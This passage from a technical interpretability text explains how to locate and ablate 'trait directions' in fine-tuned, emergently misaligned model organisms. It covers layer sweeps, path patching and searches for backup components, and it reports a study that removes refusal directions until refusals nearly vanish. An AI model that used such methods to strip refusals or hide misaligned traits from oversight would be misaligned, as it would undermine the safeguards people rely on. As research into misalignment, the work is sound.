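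These writes show how the trait signal changes, but not how each component affects behaviour. The log-probability margin at each dose shows the combined effect on the organism's preference for misaligned answers. Isolating one component's effect would require a version of the nested intervention. For example, with the organism's signal set to 9, the researcher would copy the component's activation from the original model at the matching value, 7.

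The true/false experiments compared two prompts in one network, but this version compares two networks. If fine-tuning changed the component's own weights, the copied activation will include the effect of that change as well as the response to the signal. Using Nadaf's paired readings of one answer would keep the comparison within one network, but it would test the response to a described persona, which may differ from the response to a trait learned in fine-tuning.

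The researcher can also check the original model by raising its signal from 6 towards 10. A counterweight that existed before the organism's fine-tuning should oppose this increase. Such a counterweight is plausible because Ahmad and colleagues found that the main counterweights in their instruction-tuned models also responded in the versions that had only been pretrained. If a component responds in the organism but not in the original model, fine-tuning may have created or strengthened the response.

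### Replacing the signal instead of zeroing it

To test whether extra trait signal causes the misalignment, setting the organism's signal to the original model's value can be cleaner than zeroing it, because it removes only the extra 4 units. Zeroing also removes 6 units that the well-behaved original model has, and later components may react to their loss for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Zeroing can make compensation look larger than replacement does. In the table, replacement removes 4 units and later components restore 2.6 of them, or 65%. Zeroing removes 10 units and later components restore 8, or 80%. The higher percentage is partly due to the model's response to an unusually low signal.

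Replacement also avoids very large doses where the two models barely differ. If the signal is 10 in the organism and 9.8 in the original model, zeroing it is a dose of −99, while replacement changes it by only 0.2. The researcher should therefore use the pair of values at each token position rather than one average for the whole text.

The dose formula also shows the sign problem that may affect the "evil" vector. If the signal is −1 in the organism and −3 in the original model, zeroing it is a dose of +2. The organism's own value is +1, so zeroing moves the signal in the wrong direction, away from the original model.

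Replacing the trait signal with its value in the original model also has drawbacks. The researcher has to run the original model on the organism's text, token by token, as the organism generates it. And a normal trait signal may be unusual in combination with everything else that fine-tuning changed in the organism's activations.

Replacement can also miss a real dependence on the direction. If fine-tuning changed how later layers use the 6 units that both models share, the organism could stay misaligned at a dose of −1 even though its behaviour depends on the trait signal. Zeroing would detect this dependence. If misalignment survives replacement but disappears after zeroing, the researcher should check that the answers are still coherent and that zeroing the same signal in the original model does not cause similar disruption.

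## Ablating at several layers

To find the layers that matter to a trait, a researcher can ablate its direction at one layer, score the behaviour, and repeat this for every layer. Earlier ablations leave more components downstream that can compensate. In a 48-layer model, 38 attention layers and 38 MLPs come after an ablation at layer 10, but only three of each come after one at layer 45. The layer with the largest effect may therefore be one with too few components after it to compensate, rather than the one that matters most to the trait.

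### How a layer sweep misplaces a trait

The invented example used earlier to measure returning signal shows the problem. It has a cancelling MLP, a backup head and an independent later writer, and the intact organism ends with a signal of 8. The table shows the result of deleting the signal at just one point, for several choices of that point.

| Ablation placed after | Signal deleted | Final signal | Fall from 8 | Compensation |
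|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| MLP | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup head | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Later writer | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The early layer wrote most of the signal, yet ablating there has only a small effect. Looking only at the falls would therefore wrongly place the trait at the end of the network. Reporting the deleted signal beside each fall corrects this, because the difference between them is compensation. Larger falls at later layers are not enough to show compensation. Without the backup head, the falls would be 6, 6, 6 and 8, and the last would still be the largest because the later writer adds signal independently.

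The layer-by-layer results in *LEACE* could be misread in this way. *LEACE* repeated Elazar and colleagues' experiment, which deleted part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, but used a method that removes far fewer dimensions. Deleting the information before layer 8 hardly hurt BERT's word predictions, and deleting it at layer 11 hurt them most. The paper suggests that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and notes that probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

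But this version of BERT has 12 layers, so very little comes after layer 11 to rebuild what was lost. Elazar and colleagues had found that later layers recover much of the deleted information when the words are visible, as they were in this experiment. The same peak would appear if BERT used part of speech at every layer but could repair only the early deletions. The peak also depended on the method, and came at layer 6 with the older one, which removed 360 dimensions instead of 17.

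A sweep can also reveal mistakes in the code. Ablation cannot affect components in the ablated layer or before it, so their recorded outputs should not change. Ahmad and colleagues found a change of exactly zero in these components and treated it as a check on their pipeline rather than a finding.

### Written, readable and needed

A trait can be first written, readable and needed for the behaviour at different layers. Researchers find where it is first written by comparing what each component writes along v in the organism and in the original model, and looking for the earliest consistent difference. The trait is readable wherever the trait signal or a probe separates misaligned from aligned activations. It is needed at a layer if deleting it there changes the behaviour. A sweep measures only where the trait is needed, and its results include the later layers' response to the deletion.

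Haseeb and Tahir measured the first two separately. The gap between organism and original model was at or near its largest at layer 23 in all three organisms. They then copied the output of each attention head below layer 23, one at a time, from the organism into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original model's layer 23 activation towards the trait direction. The five heads with the largest effect in each organism were between layers 17 and 22. Copying all five at once reproduced about 22% of the gap in the medical organism, 48% in the financial one and 52% in the sports one.

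The heads that write part of the signal are therefore up to six layers earlier than the layer where it is easiest to read. The signal may start even before layer 17, because Haseeb and Tahir did not rank MLPs, and an attention head can copy something that an earlier layer wrote at another token position.

Those five heads also affect behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical organism, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and it replaced each head's whole output, not just the component along v.

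Steering experiments usually use the layer where steering has the strongest effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes researchers choosing persona vectors this way. This is a good choice for controlling a model, but that layer may not be where the model first writes the trait or where ablation has the largest effect.

### Choosing which layers to ablate

If ablating the direction at a single layer has a large effect, then the behaviour depends on the signal passing through that layer, and later layers do not fully make up for its loss. We can conclude much less from a small effect, for the reasons above.

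In a sliding window, the researcher ablates several neighbouring layers at once, such as 20 to 24, and then moves the window up. This deletes anything that components inside the window write along v. If the window has a much larger effect than ablating layer 20 alone, the behaviour probably depends on signal that layers 21 to 24 write. In the invented example, a window from the early layer to the backup head leaves a final signal of 2, compared with 5 when the researcher ablates only the early layer. The window deletes the head's 3 units, but the researcher needs the intact run to know that the head doesn't normally write them. Late windows still have fewer layers after them than early ones, so a window sweep can mislead in the same way as a single-layer sweep.

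Ablating from layer k to the end always leaves a final trait signal of zero, so only the model's behaviour is informative. If misaligned answers stop when the researcher ablates from layer 20 onwards but continue when the ablation starts at layer 30, components between those layers have probably converted the signal into a form the model can use without v. If ablating only the last few layers still stops the misaligned answers, either those layers must use the signal or the signal must affect the output directly.

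Ablating the direction at every layer up to k leaves no trait signal just after layer k, as a single ablation at k does, but it also prevents components up to layer k from reading the signal. If ablating at every layer removes more of the behaviour than the single ablation, these components must have been passing the trait on in some other form.

These designs are most useful in combination. As an example, suppose an organism gives 40% misaligned answers, and the researcher obtains the following rates.

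| Layers ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 20 only | 30% |
| 20 to the end | 12% |
| Start to 20 | 22% |
| Every layer | 4% |

The first two ablations are identical up to layer 20, so the drop from 30% to 12% comes from deleting what later layers write along v. Those layers could be compensating for the ablation or writing along v independently of it. The drop from 30% to 22% comes from stopping earlier components from reading the signal. These two effects can interact, so the two drops need not add up to the combined effect.

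Ablating the direction at every layer is the broadest test of whether the behaviour depends on it. In the example with the backup head, this reduces the final signal from 5 to 0 by removing both what the backup restores and what the independent later writer adds. The signal would also have fallen to 0 if the early layer had written nothing and the later writer had produced all of it. The result therefore shows that the behaviour depends on the direction, but not where the trait began or whether anything compensated.

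### Comparisons on misaligned models

According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared ablating a direction at one layer with ablating it at every layer. They computed the direction at layer 24 of a model organism that gave 17% misaligned answers. Removing it at layer 24 alone lowered the rate to 4%, a reduction of about 76%, and removing it at every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%, a reduction of about 98.5%.

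Most of what survived the single ablation therefore still depended on the direction at other layers. Later layers may have compensated for the ablation, they may have written along the direction as they would have without the ablation, or components before layer 24 may have already read the signal and passed it on. Ablating from layer 24 to the end would have distinguished the third explanation from the first two, and recording the later layers' writes would have distinguished the first two from each other.

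These reductions are much larger than the 36% that Nadaf obtained at three layers. One possible reason is that Soligo and colleagues took their direction from the misaligned organism, not from the original model. The number of layers could also explain some of the difference, but not all, since even their single-layer ablation achieved a larger reduction than Nadaf's three-layer ablation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found a large effect, apparently from ablating at one layer. They trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and ablated its own misalignment direction at layer 32. The rate of answers that were both misaligned and coherent fell by about 71%, from 4.48% to 1.30%. This leaves less misalignment to explain than Nadaf's result, but the starting rate was so low that what remains is hard to study.

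They then ablated a direction taken from the same base model after it was trained on insecure code, and the rate rose to 15.28%. The medical and insecure-code directions were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.02 across the layers, so the ablation should have left nearly all of the medical trait signal in place. Li and colleagues conclude that a misalignment direction does not always transfer between training datasets. Their result is also a reason to test a direction from another model at one layer before ablating it at all of them, since a harmful effect could grow with each added layer.

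### What every-layer ablation guarantees

If the researcher deletes the component along v at every token position and after every write, no later attention head or MLP can read the trait signal along that direction. The deletion also has to happen between each layer's attention heads and its MLP, because in most models the MLP reads what the attention heads have just added. The researcher must ablate each token's starting vector too. Editing the weights so that nothing writes along v would have the same effect.

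The guarantee covers only one direction. A refusal to warn the user or a tendency to recommend large risks could have its own direction, and the organism could keep that behavior while v stays at zero. This can happen even if the later layers don't respond to the ablation.

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at an activation's class if and only if every class has the same average activation. With two classes, misaligned and aligned, the averages differ by a single vector d, which researchers use to compute a trait direction. Deleting the direction of d makes the averages equal, so no linear classifier can recover the label from those activations. This result is exact only for the layer and answers used to compute d.

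A non-linear component can tell the classes apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, a and b. Misaligned activations take the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and aligned ones take (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of averages is zero and there is nothing to ablate. But an MLP can compute |a + b| − |a − b|, which is 2 for every misaligned activation and −2 for every aligned one. *LEACE* conjectures that, in general, nobody can make a concept undetectable to every non-linear component without destroying other information. Model organisms may not hide a trait in this way, though. The near-complete effect that Soligo and colleagues found suggests that theirs relied mainly on one linear direction.

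### One direction for all layers or one for each

Soligo and colleagues removed the same direction, taken from layer 24, at every layer they ablated. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it may miss the trait at layers where the model represents it differently.

*LEACE* uses a procedure called concept scrubbing, which works through the layers in order, starting from the first. The researcher fits the deletion for one layer, applies it, and runs the altered activations through the next layer before fitting the next deletion. If the directions for all layers were instead computed in the intact model and applied together, the later ones might no longer fit once the earlier layers were ablated.

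Suppose, for example, that the average difference between misaligned and aligned activations is (3, 0) just after layer 20, and that layer 21 adds (0, 1), giving (3, 1). The researcher ablates the first coordinate at layer 20, which causes a backup in layer 21 to write (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). The direction computed after layer 21 in the intact model points along (3, 1). Removing it from (0, 2) leaves (−0.6, 1.8), which has 90% of the original squared length. Concept scrubbing would compute the new difference, (0, 2), and remove all of it.

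Recomputing directions after an ablation is a reasonable way to delete a returned signal, though an unreliable way to measure one. But misaligned and aligned answers differ in content, and later layers will keep representing that difference as they process the text. Deleting it again at each layer could remove much of the model's ability to follow an answer's content. Nadaf's paired readings of one answer would reduce this problem, because the words are the same in both.

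*LEACE* also changes the formula for the deletion. With two classes, it reduces to

h′ = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where μ is the average activation over both classes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. Like directional ablation, this moves the activation along d. But it gives less weight to dimensions that vary a great deal for other reasons, and it moves both classes to their common average instead of setting the signal to zero. The result is the smallest average change that makes the classes linearly inseparable.

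However, estimating Σ takes far more data than estimating d. The paper used about four million tokens, and storing all their activations between layers took up to 500 gigabytes. Fifty pairs of answers would be too few to estimate Σ reliably in a stream with thousands of dimensions.

### Steering at several layers

Subtracting a fixed vector can also suppress a trait, but doing so at a single layer is not always enough. Nadaf notes that in Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025), steering against a trait at one layer during training did not always stop the model from acquiring it.

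Subtracting the full vector at several layers counts the same shift repeatedly, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward. Suppose the difference between misaligned and aligned activations along v is 4 units at layer 20, 5 at layer 21 and 7 at layer 22. Subtracting all three removes 16 units by layer 22, where the difference was only 7. Subtracting only the increase at each layer, which is 4, then 1, then 2, avoids the double counting. In general, if v_ℓ is the full difference vector at layer ℓ (not a unit vector), the researcher subtracts v_ℓ at the first layer and v_ℓ − v_(ℓ−1) at each later one. These amounts add up to the difference at the last layer.

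This correction still assumes that later layers write the same thing whether or not the earlier signal is there. In the invented example, the signal grows by 10 at the early layer and then falls by 4 at the MLP. Subtracting the 10 leaves the MLP nothing to cancel, so it writes 0. Subtracting its usual change of −4 then puts 4 units of trait signal back. Directional ablation avoids both problems because it removes only the signal present at each layer.

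### How many directions to remove

If misalignment survives ablating one direction at every layer, the researcher can remove two directions, then three, and so on, and plot the misaligned rate against the number removed. The best example of such a curve is for refusal, which is a behaviour developers want rather than a misaligned trait. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions on harmful requests and took the directions that accounted for most of the difference. He then removed the leading directions from the layers between 45% and 70% of the way through the network and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts.

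| Directions removed | Llama refusals | Llama refusals, random directions | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

In Llama, removing five directions had no more effect than removing random ones, but removing 20 nearly eliminated refusals, so a test that stopped at five would have been misleading. Nakamura suggests that Llama represents refusal redundantly, and says his data do not rule out other explanations. One is compensation, but he did not record the later layers' outputs. With 20 directions, refusals fell from 10% in the narrow band to zero when he widened it to between 30% and 85% of the network's depth, so the extra layers had a further but fairly small effect at that rank.

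The variation a direction accounts for is a poor guide to its importance. In Llama, removing the second direction alone left refusals at 99%. Averaged over layers, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the difference in Llama, 16 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma. But removing a single direction was enough to stop Gemma refusing. For a trait, it would make more sense to rank directions by how much removing each one lowers the log-probability margin on a separate set of questions. This ranking can still miss directions that matter only in combination.

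A researcher can't be sure at any rank that the whole trait is gone. A practical rule is to stop adding directions when several in a row lower the misaligned rate no more than random ones do, or when the answers deteriorate too far. *BLOCK-EM* limited deterioration in a similar way when ranking features for steering, recording the strongest effect each feature could have with at most 10% of answers incoherent. The researcher should choose the rank on one set of questions and report the result on another, because the more ranks they try, the more likely it is that one does well by chance.

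Ablating more directions without checking what they represent can also remove abilities the model needs. Nadaf describes an experiment by Casademunt and colleagues (2025) that ablated the leading directions during fine-tuning without first interpreting them. This prevented misalignment but also destroyed performance on the intended task.

### Damage that looks like success

Each ablation changes the input to the next layer, so ablating at many layers can move activations further from those that occurred in training. In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction loss of the largest LLaMA model tested from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.62. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech.

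In three of its four Pythia models, though, the loss rose above 2.66 bits per byte, the score of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Losing part-of-speech information should make a model worse at using context, but not worse than a predictor that ignores it, so some of the increase was probably general damage. As in Nadaf's experiment, the random control cannot exclude this, because it matched the erased subspace only in size. A cruder eraser did even more harm in every model, and the paper acknowledges that using it alone would have exaggerated the models' dependence on part of speech.

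Ablating at every layer can make a misaligned model organism seem less misaligned when it has only become less coherent. Suppose that before the ablation, 95 of 100 answers are coherent and 30 of those are misaligned. Afterwards, only 20 of 100 are coherent and 6 of those are misaligned. The misaligned rate over all answers falls from 30% to 6%, but the rate among coherent answers barely changes, from 32% to 30%. Researchers should therefore report both rates.

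Refusal experiments have a similar weakness. Nakamura counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 15 keywords, so gibberish would normally count as compliance. He checked the keywords against a language-model judge, but only on Llama with zero, three or five directions removed. He did not check them for the ablations of 20 and 50 directions, where refusals almost vanished.

Misalignment can fall without reducing coherence. After Haseeb and Tahir replaced five attention heads, the number of coherent answers rose in all three organisms, for example from 118 to 132 of 144 in the financial one. This is better evidence of a specific effect than a fall in misalignment alone, although a coherent answer can still be useless or wrong.

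To limit the damage, a researcher can set the trait signal at every layer to its value in the original model instead of to zero. Later components still cannot read any extra trait signal along v.

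## Path patching and the search for backup components

Ablating a trait direction over a range of layers can show that those layers help the trait survive, but not which attention heads or MLPs are responsible. Path patching can narrow this down. A researcher changes what one component sends to chosen later components, holds every other output at a recorded value, and measures the effect on the model's answers.

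Wang and colleagues used an early version of path patching to map the name-completion circuit. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through a network.

### Changing one route at a time

Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. For an input x, the final stream is

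y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)).

The input appears four times because it can reach the output by four routes: directly, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, or through f₀ and then f₁. To test only the route through both layers, the researcher substitutes another input x′ in that one place:

y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′)).

If y barely changes, f₁ makes little use of f₀'s output, at least on these inputs. An ordinary ablation of f₀ couldn't show this, because it would also remove f₀'s direct contribution to the final output.

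Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared how one network processes two different texts. They did not test comparing two networks on the same text, but a researcher studying a trait can do this with the model organism and the original model.

1. Run both models on the same questions and fixed answers. Record the output of every attention head and MLP at every token position, and the normalisation scales.
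2. Choose a sender, such as the MLP at layer 20. Split its output c into the part along the trait direction v and the remainder, and change only the part along v. If t is the new value, the change is (t − v·c)v. Setting t to the original model's value removes what fine-tuning added, and setting it to zero deletes the signal.
3. Choose the receivers, which are later components that might react. Add the change to each receiver's recorded input and recompute its output.
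4. Run the organism with the receivers' new outputs and hold everything else at its recorded values. The sender's direct contribution to the final stream also stays as it was, unless that route is part of the test.
5. Compare the log-probability margin with its value in the intact organism.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend rewrites such as splitting an activation into one direction and a remainder. The two parts add up to the original activation, so the split itself doesn't change the model's output. If one receiver comes before another, the researcher must decide whether the earlier receiver's new output should reach the later one.

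An attention head can receive a signal through its queries, keys or values. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Patching only the values tests whether the head copies the trait signal, while patching the queries or keys tests whether the signal affects where the head attends.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated these inputs to study how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence. They scored an explanation by replacing every route it excluded as unimportant and measuring how much the loss on each token changed, compared with replacing every route through the heads in question. A standard explanation with one simple route into each kind of input accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Adding routes that this explanation had omitted raised the figure to 73.5%. A plausible account of how a trait signal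 travels could be just as incomplete.

### Freezing the later components

In the hypothetical model organism used to measure returning signal, deleting the early layer's contribution of 10 units lowers the final signal from 8 to 5 when later components can react. If those components are frozen at their outputs from the intact model, the signal falls to −2. This fall of 10 is the deletion's direct effect, which compensation had reduced to 3.

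Starting from this frozen state, the researcher can release the later components one by one, in the order of their layers.

| Components free to react | MLP | Backup head | Later writer | Final signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP and backup head | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Releasing the later writer changes nothing, which confirms that it writes independently of the early signal.

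The order of release matters. If the researcher released the backup head while the MLP was still frozen, the head would read a signal of −4. The head writes nothing at a signal of 6 and writes 3 at a signal of 0, but we don't know what it writes at −4, a value it would never receive in either the intact or the ablated organism.

The final signal of −2 is artificial for the same reason. The MLP writes −4 only when it reads 10 units of trait signal, so the organism could never reach a state where the MLP writes −4 with no earlier signal to cancel. The figure helps work out how much each component restored, but it doesn't predict how the organism would behave. It is below the original model's signal of zero, so answers from this frozen state could seem more aligned than the original model's. A researcher who wants to know what the organism does after an ablation should let every component react.

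Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching because it disturbs less of the network than replacing a whole component, which keeps interventions closer to the model's normal activity. This advantage shrinks as the researcher freezes more components that would otherwise react.

### When to freeze normalisation

The normalisation scale can change even when every head and MLP is frozen, so a researcher measuring a direct effect should freeze the scale too. It should be left free when measuring an ablation's full effect on behaviour, since the model organism would normally recompute it. Running the test with the heads and MLPs frozen, once with the scale frozen and once with it free, shows how much of the repair comes from the final normalisation.

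The final normalisation scale affects the answer margin but not the trait signal, which the researcher measures in the residual stream before normalisation. The scales in front of earlier components can affect both. If deleting the trait signal reduces the stream's norm, normalisation slightly enlarges everything else a later head receives, and the head may respond to that change instead of to the missing signal. Freezing the scale in front of that head separates the two causes.

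Before freezing anything in this way, Gong and colleagues replayed the recorded scales in an otherwise intact run and confirmed that the logits matched the originals to within 0.001.

### Why testing routes can miss a backup

A researcher can't test every route. Each attention layer or MLP after the ablation doubles the number of routes, because a route can pass through it or skip it. If the ablation is at layer 20 of a 48-layer model, 28 of each remain. That gives 2⁵⁶ routes to the output, or about 72 quadrillion, before counting separate heads or token positions.

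One shortcut is to rank the components and add them to the explanation in order. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for prompts in which GPT-2 Small completes a range of numbers. Keeping only two of its 144 attention heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour by their measure, and keeping eight recovered 98.0%.

Even a score of 98% doesn't show that the other heads are irrelevant. Suppose five components all compute the same answer and the output follows the majority. An explanation that includes any three of them predicts the output perfectly, whatever happens to the other two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a case like this to explain that their score measures whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Someone studying an ablation needs to find the two omitted components, because they could sustain the behaviour after the other three are removed.

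### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backup components. The researcher supplies a primary set of components already known to matter, then ablates each other component twice, once with the primary set intact and once with it removed. Ablating a backup should have a larger effect when the primary set is removed.

In the invented organism, the early signal takes the place of the primary set. The table shows the absolute change in the final signal from removing each later component.

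| Component removed | Effect with early signal present | Effect with early signal deleted | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4 (8 to 12) | 0 (5 to 5) | −4 |
| Backup head | 0 (8 to 8) | 3 (5 to 2) | 3 |
| Later writer | 2 (8 to 6) | 2 (5 to 3) | 0 |

Ranking components by how much their effect grows puts the backup head first and the MLP last, even though the MLP accounts for 4 of the 7 units of compensation. The MLP's effect shrinks because removing it makes no difference once it has no signal to cancel. Conditional co-ablation is therefore a way to search for backups, but finding erasers still requires comparing what each component writes.

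Gong and colleagues measure the effect on the whole next-token distribution, not on one answer. If δᵢ is the change in the logit of token i and pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, the size of an effect is

E(δ) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄)²,

where δ̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component's score is E when the primary set is missing minus E when it is present.

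Computing the score takes two ablation runs per component, plus two reference runs shared by all components. Gong and colleagues scored the 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts. Scoring every token of a long answer would take longer.

The formula behind their proof about dormant backups shows why the second set of ablations is necessary. Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and let a be the backup's activation. Together they contribute

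q + (1 − q)a

to the output. When q is 1, the backup's term is multiplied by zero, so the output depends on a only after the primary component is gone.

### How well the method finds backups

To test the ranking, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers in GPT-2 Small as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, for which guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard importance score from the intact model. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement came from subtracting the importance each head had before the removal.

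Despite the high score, only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be undocumented backups, but a researcher would have to test each one.

The ranking depends on removing the right primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the behaviour and in overall effect on the output. With these sets, ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Including the wrong heads harmed the ranking more than leaving out some of the right ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered ROC-AUC from 0.94 to 0.74, while using just one of the three name movers still gave 0.94.

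Gong and colleagues did almost as well with one measurement from the intact model. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, and this ranking reached 0.93. The result doesn't contradict their proof, which covers scores computed for each component separately and backups that are perfectly dormant. But it weakens the practical case for the extra ablations, at least for backups that are already partly active.

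The heads near the top carry out some of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the drop varied widely.

They also checked whether adding the top eight heads to the primary circuit made it respond to removing the name movers as the full model does. Incompleteness, the difference between the two responses, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 logits. The documented circuit, which includes backups, had an incompleteness of 0.30, and adding random heads to the primary circuit gave 0.50. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, so low incompleteness is not enough to identify backups.

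The evidence from other models is less direct, because nobody has documented their backup components. Gong and colleagues studied eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, as the primary set. They removed these heads along with the ten highest-ranked other heads. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the induction heads along with ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

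A set of generally important heads would also beat random ones on this test, and some simpler rankings did as well or better. In GPT-Neo, heads chosen by their ordinary ablation effect caused 8.8 times as much damage as random heads, compared with 4.6 times for those chosen by conditional co-ablation. A gradient-based score was slightly ahead on average across model families. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which is another reason not to treat these results as proof of backups.

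Gong and colleagues also compared each head's score in GPT-2 Small with its contribution to the repair, which they measured by freezing that head alone. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score is therefore better for choosing heads to investigate than for estimating how much each one compensates.

### Searching for backups of a trait

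The same comparison should work when the researcher removes a trait direction instead of a set of heads, although Gong and colleagues did not try this. The researcher would measure how much removing each later component changes the answer margin, with and without the direction ablated at layer 20, and rank the components by how much the ablation increased that effect. The margin is a better outcome than the whole next-token distribution, which also reflects changes in wording unrelated to misalignment.

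A component's measured effect can grow after the ablation even if its output stays the same. Suppose a later component doesn't depend on the ablated direction and writes 2 units of signal toward the misaligned answer both before and after the ablation. If the organism's initial preference for that answer is very strong, removing the 2 units hardly matters. The ablation weakens the preference, so removing the same 2 units could then make a large difference.

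Path patching can rule this out. With the ablation in place, the researcher freezes the candidate's output at the value it has in the intact organism. Freezing the backup head at 0 lowers the final signal from 5 to 2, so the head's reaction to the ablation was restoring 3 units. Freezing the later writer at 2 leaves the signal at 5.

### Tracing heads in misaligned organisms

Haseeb and Tahir have come closest to tracing the components behind a misaligned trait, though they did not look for backups. They ranked 368 attention heads in each organism by copying each head's output into the original model and measuring how far this moved the model towards the trait direction.

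Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18, counting from zero, ranked among the top five in all three organisms. This overlap would be extremely unlikely if the rankings were unrelated. But shared heads were more likely because all three organisms came from the same original model, and because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three trait directions from the same pairs of answers.

The shared heads also seem to function similarly across organisms. Haseeb and Tahir replaced these heads' outputs in one organism with those from another and measured the organism's preference between fixed answers. Relative to a baseline using the original model's outputs, this restored 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect, depending on the pair of organisms.

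They replaced each organism's top five heads with the original model's versions and tested ten sets of random heads from the same layers for comparison.

| Organism | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The traced heads clearly matter in the financial and sports organisms. The evidence is weaker in the medical organism, because the 95% interval for the difference from random heads (1.7 to 20.2 percentage points) starts close to zero.

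These are total effects, like those in the experiment that copied 17 heads, because every other component could change in response. Some of the remaining misalignment could come from backups, but it could equally come from MLPs or from heads that were already contributing. A simpler possible explanation for the medical organism is that its five heads carry less of the trait, since they reproduced a much smaller share of the gap at layer 23 than the other organisms' heads.

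The ranking would also miss a dormant backup, because Haseeb and Tahir copied each head's output from an intact organism, where such a backup writes no trait signal. Using the five traced heads as the primary set for conditional co-ablation would be a natural next experiment.

### Interactions between components

Patching a head from the organism into the original model can give a different result from patching the same head in the opposite direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference for pairs of prompts in one model and calls it an interaction, because it reflects how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network.

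The same arithmetic applies to two models. Suppose the answer margin is 0.20 in the organism and −0.40 in the original. Inserting the organism's head into the original raises the original's margin to −0.30, so the head adds 0.10. Inserting the original's head into the organism lowers the organism's margin to 0.15, so the organism's head accounts for only 0.05 there. The interaction is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. A negative value means that the head matters less in the organism than in the original, as we would expect if other components of the organism can produce the same effect.

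Patching in either direction misses some components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing single heads in the intact GPT-2 Small underrates the backup name movers, because negative interaction lowers their scores. Inserting single heads into the other run gives near-zero scores to heads whose output matters only when certain other heads are also active. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads by insertion, so they could have missed such heads.

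Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the possible size of an interaction grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings from patching in the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. On the name task in GPT-2 Medium, with unrelated names in the replacement prompt, the correlation was as low as 0.15. An organism and its original model may have fairly similar activations when reading the same text, which would keep interactions small. Researchers can check this by patching in both directions.

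Heads interact, so their individual scores can't simply be added up. Replacing all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the name margin by 3.68 logits, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7, presumably because some heads outside the circuit had been reducing the margin.

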